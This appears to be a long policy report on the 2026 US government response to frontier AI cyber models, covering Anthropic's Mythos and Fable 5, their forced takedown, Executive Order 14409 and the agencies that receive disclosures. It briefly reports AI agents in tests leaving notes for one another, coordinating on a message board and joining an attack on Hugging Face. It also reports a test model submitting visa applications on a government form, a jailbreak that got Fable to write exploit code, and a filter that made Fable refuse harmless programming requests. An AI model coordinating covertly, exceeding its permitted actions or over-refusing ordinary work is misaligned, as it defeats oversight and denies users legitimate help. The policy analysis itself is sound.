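On 17 April, ten days after the announcement, a Trump adviser told Axios that the White House chief of staff was meeting Amodei to hear him out and "start to plot a way forward". The White House put National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross in charge of the response. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026) reported that the White House also opposed Anthropic's proposal to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations. At the time, no rule governed who could have such a model.

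The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* described officials who resented Cairncross's control over access and others who feared the whole response was an overreaction. In early May, Hassett compared the oversight under consideration to the approval of new drugs, which alarmed administration allies who had supported its hands-off policy.

The White House then invited the leaders of five technology companies to watch President Trump sign an executive order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that it cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the leaders were already flying to Washington. Axios reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that Trump had spoken to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks since the previous evening. Trump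 told journalists that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would turn into a licensing system, although the draft order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting.

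Other objections were more practical. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release, and an industry source asked Axios whether companies could share the model with allied governments during that time. The source also wondered why the Treasury would lead the work on software flaws when CISA and NIST had more experience. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model, since developers had released six in a recent three-month period.

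Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences from the May draft. The new order cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and it required the drafters of the testing process to also consult the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument.

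A reasonable argument for the shorter period is that OpenAI previewed a model with similar abilities about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, so a 90-day review would have lasted longer than Anthropic's lead. But 30 days is very little time to fix flaws, and nearly all those Mythos had found were still unfixed when Anthropic announced it.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about Fable's release several times and heard no objection.

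On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that users could jailbreak Anthropic's new models. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained national security threat. (The Decoder reports instead that the government's later letter set the 90-minute deadline.) The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.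 The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night to say that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic tested the finding on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but independent experts reached similar conclusions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those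 of other public models, including Chinese ones.

The government ran its own tests, according to the US official, but has published much less about them than Anthropic has. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the company's first fixes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new safety filter, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

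OpenAI was preparing its own release during the dispute. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman told staff on 24 June that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer", after discussions with two White House offices. Two days later, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, to about 20 customers. Its public announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder, mentioning only that the company had shared the participants' names with the government. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but did not want it to become "the long-term default".

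OpenAI had assessed Sol as below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. But the company acknowledged that such tests could not cover every way of combining the model with other tools, which was a fair argument for a gradual release.

### Sorting the failures

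| Who was surprised | What they had been told | Form of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| European bank regulators, April | What Anthropic had published; most had no access to the model | Closest to not being told |
| Heads of large US banks, April | A warning on launch day; several banks were testing the model a week later | Told late, but with time to act |
| Senior federal officials, April | Private warnings by 29 March at the latest | Told somewhat late, with no plan |
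| Federal officials, June | Notice of Fable's release; previews of Sol's abilities and OpenAI's plans | Told in time, with no working procedure |

The administration did accuse Anthropic of withholding information, but about a customer rather than about what Mythos could do. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June letter, after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had always worked with the government on expanding access, and had cut off the customer, a global telecoms company, without the threat of controls. Public evidence does not show who is right.

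There is more evidence that officials lacked a plan. On 3 June, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter from its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, who complained that Bessent had "merely convened a meeting" with bank chiefs and asked Anthropic for access. The administration had also cut CISA's workforce by almost a third and proposed a rule that would let bank examiners act on a security weakness only if serious harm was likely, rather than merely possible, as before. Warren is a political opponent, and her account leaves out the federal work on Mythos outside the Treasury. Still, a bank supervisor might well struggle under that rule to show that an attack using an undiscovered flaw was likely.

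The new executive order did not provide a working procedure in time for Fable. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a testing process, but Anthropic released the model only a week after Trump signed. Officials accused the company of failing to "honor" the order, but participation was voluntary and the process did not yet exist. The cancelled ceremony made little difference, because an order signed on 21 May with the same 60 days would have produced a process by 20 July, which was also too late.

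### Would earlier notice have helped?

The March framework is the best argument for earlier formal notice. If Anthropic had been required to report Mythos when its staff began using it on 24 February, the White House would have known about the model more than three weeks before publishing a policy that it soon had to reconsider. Officials would also have had six weeks to prepare for the launch.

Frazier and Rozenshtein made a related argument on 26 May, five days after the cancelled signing. They warned that without an orderly process, the White House would respond to an AI cyber threat with whatever it could put together under political pressure, and would probably go too far. The June letter arrived 17 days later. Their prediction was a good one, except that the letter followed a disputed research report rather than the kind of emergency they had imagined.

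But notice alone would not have been enough. Anthropic had worked with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. In the weeks before Fable's launch, government testers joined a large effort to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). So the government had more notice of Fable than of Mythos Preview, yet it responded more abruptly to Fable. It lacked an agreed standard for how serious a finding had to be before officials should shut a model down.

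Anthropic has since begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort the attacks take and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Companies benefit from low scores, so government testers would need to score jailbreaks themselves. If this standard had existed, officials might have asked for a better filter and left the model online while Anthropic built it.

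Officials could have learned from public trends that they would soon need a plan for a model like Mythos, but not which ability would jump, or when. The trends therefore only partly support the argument that officials needed no special notice. Mythos's score on the CyberGym test was a moderate improvement that would not have astonished anyone following the field, but its leap in working attacks on Firefox was much harder to foresee. Officials had much better warning of Sol. Jack Clark of Anthropic had predicted in April that rivals would soon catch up, and in June OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test while using about a third as much output.

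Sacks blamed Anthropic for the alarm. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks conceded in the same remarks that there was some truth in the warning, and UK AISI's tests and the thousands of serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found suggest there was a good deal. The danger in June was much less clear, and by then Anthropic was arguing for calm. Its warnings in April may still have contributed to the later reaction, because they led officials to treat anything at Mythos's level as a threat without giving them a way to judge a small failure in its safeguards.

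### What the episode cost

Fable was unavailable for more than 18 days. The loss to Anthropic is hard to measure, but the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the ban's effect on Anthropic's planned stock market listing. In its pessimistic scenario, Anthropic was worth about $627 billion with the ban in place and about $720 billion after the government lifted it. The central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion, so the ban mainly increased the downside risk for investors. In October, Anthropic's prospectus warned that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

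Security teams in the Glasswing programme lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. In early July it was still uncertain when organisations in allied countries would regain access. For ordinary users, the new filter made Fable refuse harmless programming requests more often. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries, though he thought Europe had no real alternative.

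The government lost credibility with the security experts whose help it needs. Stamos said almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the order "an own goal". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that political appointees were choosing, without any law or oversight, who could use new models.

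In return, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. These commitments go well beyond what the company had to tell federal officials before April. However, they are voluntary, and Anthropic made them just after the government had shown that it could shut off the company's best product in an afternoon. Other developers could conclude that they should involve officials early, as OpenAI did with Sol. They could also conclude that the government may shut off a model three days after release even if the company had told officials about it several times and heard no objection.

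## The classified testing framework under Executive Order 14409

By 1 August, seven weeks after the government forced two Anthropic models offline, officials had finished setting up the review process that Executive Order 14409 called for. The process lets the government test some models before release, but the White House has not published the rules. At the end of October, the White House refused to give any part of them to a group that had sued for access.

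### The text of Section 3

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary process for using it.

Clause 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. That phrase could refer to the threshold, decisions about individual models, or both. On any reading, the director has the main say over which models are covered. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company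 might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

Clause 3(b) covers the voluntary process, which has three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure apply to this access.
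- The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

In the text of the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, and the public release may be much later. News reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. The text is unclear about a developer that skips the partner stage and sells its model to everyone at once, but the 30 days would presumably then come before that release.

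Under clause 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only Section 3 and no other federal power, so it did not protect Anthropic when the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that declines a voluntary review therefore has to consider what else the government could do.

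The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an official leaked details of a submitted model, the developer could sue only under a contract or another law.

### One model through the process

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model Heron decides to take part. It plans to give ten electricity companies access to Heron on 1 August, so they can repair their systems, and to release it to the public on 1 September. The April date for the request and the May date for the decision are guesses, because the order sets no deadline for either.

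| Date | What happens | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Tests show that Heron can break into well-protected networks | Whether the company tells anyone |
| 20 April | The company asks whether Heron is covered | When a company should ask |
| 20 May | The NSA's director decides that it is | How much of the assessment the company sees |
| 2 July | The government gets access | What officials do if they find a serious danger |
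| July | The company and officials choose the ten partners | The criteria, and who prevails if they disagree |
| 1 August | The partners get access | How long they have before the public release |
| 1 September | The company releases Heron | Whether officials publish anything |

A cooperative developer could therefore alert officials within weeks of the April tests, sooner than the EU's code of practice or the state laws would require. But officials could not try the model until 88 days after the tests, unless the company gave them access earlier. A less cooperative developer could wait until June to ask.

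The biggest gap is in the July row. If officials found on the last day of their review that Heron could shut down a power grid, the order would give them no authority to delay the release. They could ask the company to wait, or use another authority, as they did in June.

### Models that may never enter

If the company keeps Heron for its own staff, it has no planned release date from which to count back 30 days. The company could still ask whether Heron is covered, because clause 3(b) refers to models under development, but it would have little reason to. Officials also seem to prefer finished models. At a White House meeting on 4 August, they encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios.

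The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was exceptionally good at AI research or at designing biological viruses, but mediocre at hacking, would fall below the threshold. The framework may be broader. Axios' sources said it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term.

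A review in the last month before release would probably come too late to prevent an incident like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that two OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when AI agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. The break-in followed in July, while the company was still testing.

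Axios reported that during the 30-day review "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, but it could also mean government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders when officials have access. If Nolan is right, Heron's developer, whose staff started using the model on 8 March, would have used it freely for 116 days before the review began on 2 July, and then had to restrict its use for a month. That would be expensive for a company that relied on Heron to write its code, and would give it a reason to submit the model late or not at all.

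### A framework for invited companies

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. Meta and Nvidia attended, along with the three companies that had seen the draft, and Nolan reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. The administration told them it would not publish the document but would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

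The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' sources said it expressly does not restrict such models after their release. Such a restriction would be very hard to enforce, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. But excluding open models leaves out the ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that, as Nolan notes, worry Washington most.

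It was also unclear whether allied governments could serve as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Until June, CAISI published reports on its reviews of AI models, so the public could read some of the government's findings. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, then told it to pause those reports while agencies implemented the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal article. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

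An instruction was enough because publication had been largely voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

News of the pause came out in the week that the government took Fable 5 offline. Because of the pause, outsiders had to judge that dispute mostly on the company's evidence.

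### The lawsuit over the records

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July under another section of the order.

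Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) expressly leaves out the classified benchmark and thresholds. The accompanying *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the method for deciding which models are covered, and does not call for classifying the 30-day access period or the choice of partners.

The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

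Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September and reached an agreement with the government. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office withheld all 30 records it had found and claimed that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

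| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege for internal and legal advice and presidential communications |
| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privilege |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

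Officials were clearing partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. The partners' names came from confidential customer lists that officials had received, which suggests that companies propose their own customers and the government approves or rejects them. A hospital or water company that is not already a customer may have no obvious way to be considered.

The government cited the draft order as its record on legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Outsiders therefore have only the final order's general reference to the Constitution and the laws of the United States. A voluntary scheme may need little more, but the legal basis matters if companies feel unable to refuse.

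The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but the official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the seven pages may include classified details such as the threshold. Such details could justify redacting the passages that contain them, but it is hard to believe that every sentence would be dangerous to release.

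The privilege claim can also be challenged. The privilege for internal deliberations normally protects drafts and advice, but the White House had called this document complete. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, so it may be the stronger argument. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds as of early November.

### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If its questions were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and scores would rise without any gain in ability. Publishing the questions might also expose unpatched software flaws. A public threshold would let a company adjust its model to score just below it.

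Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups from the left and right took a similar position in a letter to President Trump. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

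Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. The changes are a weak reason for secrecy, because the government could publish dated versions, as AI companies do with their safety frameworks. National security is a stronger reason for withholding some passages than others. The Congressional Research Service warned that attackers might target federal systems holding sensitive details of many models, so the government has reason to hide how it stores those details. A list of trusted partners would also show thieves which organisations have a powerful hacking model. But an attacker would gain very little from knowing how officials choose partners, how long a review lasts or which law they rely on.

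Secrecy about the benchmark also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good. They could not repeat a classified test on weaker models, as Anthropic did with Amazon's findings about Fable. Officials would miss dangerous models if the threshold were too high and spend their time on harmless ones if it were too low. Members of Congress could examine the benchmark in closed session, but Protect Democracy's complaint alleged that Congress had not seen even the framework.

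The complaint also raised the possibility of favouritism. Officials who choose a model's first users can help some companies and shut out others, and without published criteria nobody can show that they chose fairly. This would be a concern under any government, and more so under one that had been fighting a major developer in court.

Protect Democracy contrasted the government's silence with the response to the Hugging Face incident. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. The same day, METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, described how about 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and some 700 had joined the attack. Although an account of a past failure is easier to publish than a current security procedure, evaluators working to prevent another escape cannot tell whether the federal review tests for escapes.

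Smaller developers outside the August meeting do not know what security the government expects, what logs they must keep or whether their staff would lose access to a model for a month. Semafor reported concern in the industry that such companies might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. The letter to Trump warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench their models and help them capture their regulator. Nolan found fears among open-source developers that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

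These market effects are still predictions. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, and Nolan notes that excluding open models could help companies trying to catch up by leaving them fewer obstacles. But a small developer approaching the threshold cannot know how close it is. It can ask officials about a particular model, but by then it may already have built its security systems and promised customers a launch date.

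## Which agencies receive disclosures: CAISI, the NSA and others

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director the main say over which models the government reviews, but a developer could reasonably take a disclosure to half a dozen other offices. Anthropic briefed CAISI, CISA and senior federal officials about Mythos Preview. Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary when he was worried about Fable 5. By October, a new task force under the director of national intelligence was also asking companies to report to the government.

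When they receive a report, some of these offices can test the model, some can warn a power company and some can order other agencies to act, but none does all three well.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. It could not compel companies to cooperate, so it relied on voluntary agreements, first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The Trump administration kept the institute but removed "safety" from its name.

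On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said that updated versions of the two older agreements were still in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed its description of the new agreements from its website without giving a reason. CAISI kept testing models, so the agreements probably remained in force.

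Transformer describes CAISI as small but widely respected, with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, and a loan from a federal technology fund raised that to about $15 million in 2026. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

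In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of White House hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

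### Tests with little influence

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model a few days before the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. But Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and several business leaders. No law requires the government or the companies to follow CAISI's advice.

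Government tests mattered more once the models were offline, because Anthropic trained a better filter only after CAISI and the NSA rejected its first fixes.

Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The public can therefore see more of what UK AISI achieves. The difference is weak evidence that CAISI's testers are less skilled, because they may have reported their findings privately. In earlier tests, both bodies had found ways past the companies' filters.

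### Closer to the White House

In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly asked both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

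Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might change or play down findings to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts would be in charge of policy. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

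The events of June give the second view some support, since good tests are of limited use if decision-makers ignore them. The informality is a bigger problem than the closeness. If nobody has written down who supervises the testers, Congress will struggle to establish who approved a result or asked for a change. Because CAISI has published no reports since the summer, outsiders have nothing to check officials' statements against.

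### CISA's wait for Mythos Preview

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps the owners of power grids, banks and water systems defend their networks. It would have led the response to a model that could attack infrastructure under the 2024 plan by O'Brien and colleagues. When such a model appeared in April 2026, CISA received a briefing but no access to the model.

Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that CAISI was testing Mythos Preview and the NSA was using it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic, yet CISA, the main civilian cyber defence agency, had no access. Security teams at infrastructure companies often rely on CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first. From a briefing, CISA could warn them that the model was dangerous, but it couldn't run the model on the software they used.

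The reason for the delay is unclear. CISA was short of staff after a year of cuts, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The administration had also proposed cutting up to $707 million from CISA's next budget. But a better-funded CISA might also have had to wait, because Anthropic chose the first users and no rule made anyone responsible for including the agency. Cairncross was negotiating access for civilian agencies, and the Treasury was also negotiating.

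CISA got full access in June, about two months after the launch, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. A US official said that Cairncross's office had not yet set clear parameters for using the model. Technology leaders at other federal agencies had complained privately that the office had not told them enough about how to scan for flaws with it. Such guidance matters because scanning a live network could disrupt it, and the results would list ways to break in. Without clear rules, a cautious official might not use the model.

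### British testers told to wait

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported the request on 24 September, citing a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The White House did not reply to either outlet, and both companies declined to comment.

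The unnamed official gave the only American explanation, saying the request was meant to ensure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, it had not been obvious to outsiders, because the leading developers had regularly let UK AISI test their models before release.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. It said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called the White House request the institute's second blow that month.

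Testing first in America has a security benefit. If a model finds a serious flaw in American government software, officials will want to fix it before any foreign agency, even an ally's, can find it. But testing first in America also leaves allies less time to test. Under the timetable in the executive order, American officials would get the hypothetical model Heron on 2 July and finish by 1 August. British testers would then have only 31 days before the public release on 1 September. If the company skipped the partner stage and the American review ran until release day, the British would have no time to test before release. Companies would also lose a second opinion from testers who have repeatedly found weaknesses in their models.

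The administration dropped the request within weeks. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The US government and the companies did not immediately comment on that report either. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the Telegraph as reporting that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. Washington could reverse the decision just as quickly.

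### A task force for incident reports

On 4 October, President Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job includes coordinating the government's work with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) described CISA as "nowhere to be seen" in the project.

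The Force's first case began on 8 October, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had filled in a public form on the department's website and submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and the model had not compromised the department's systems. The next day, the Force announced that AI companies must report and fix security incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

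Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build the reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

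So far, the system seems to be designed for incidents rather than capabilities. The State Department was the obvious agency to notify about the visa applications, because the model had used its form. But a new capability threatens many organisations at once, and often none in particular. Under this system, as under the EU's incident rules, Heron's developer might have nothing to report after its April tests.

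On 3 December, the Force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of September's nonbinding safety accord. Companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. It is not yet clear whether the auditors' findings will go to the government, or to which part of it.

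### Comparing the recipients

The ratings below are rough judgements based mainly on what each body did or could do in 2026.

| Recipient | Technical skill | Clearance for secrets | Independence | Ability to act | Accountability to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | High for testing models, but few staff | Needs security agencies for most intelligence | Falling, as staff answer to the White House | Can only advise | Low since its public reports stopped |
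| NSA | Very high for hacking, lower for other risks | Very high | Part of the Defense Department | Has the main say over which models are covered | Very low, because most of its work is secret |
| CISA | High for defending networks | High | Part of Homeland Security | Can warn infrastructure owners, but has lost many staff | Moderate |
| Treasury | Knows banks better than AI models | High | Led by a member of the cabinet | Can summon bank chiefs at short notice | Moderate |
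| White House | Limited, and some experts are leaving | Very high | None from the president | Can direct other agencies | Voters can judge it, but it can keep its advice secret |
| Congress | Limited | Depends on the committee | Strong | Can legislate, fund and investigate, but slowly | High for public work, lower for secret briefings |
| State offices | Mostly untested on AI | Usually low | Strong towards Washington | Can enforce state law | Limited by exemptions from records requests |

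The NSA looks like the natural recipient for a report about Heron, since it can judge the hacking results and protect secrets. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and Defense One observes that American intelligence and military hackers can use such models to speed up their own attacks. The NSA might therefore want to keep secret a flaw that CISA would want fixed. Assessing a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of biology would also require experts from outside the NSA.

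The White House can act fastest, so reporting directly to it helps when a decision is urgent. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the people judging the danger there may have political or commercial reasons to exaggerate or dismiss it.

The White House does not always act as one office either. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was planning to leave, as was Sriram Krishnan, who had a leading role in writing the administration's AI policy.

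Bessent had no direct responsibility for testing AI, but one source told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators trusted him as "a sober actor". That trust probably helps explain why Amazon called him about Fable. Personal trust is useful in an emergency, but a reporting system can't depend on it, because the next Treasury Secretary may have no interest in AI.

### One recipient or several

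People who want a single recipient mostly worry about confusion. O'Brien and colleagues proposed one coordinator to receive reports and pass them to the right defenders. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) called for clear accountability in federal AI leadership. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that proposes that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. If that designation had been in place in April, CISA would have had a much stronger claim to Mythos Preview.

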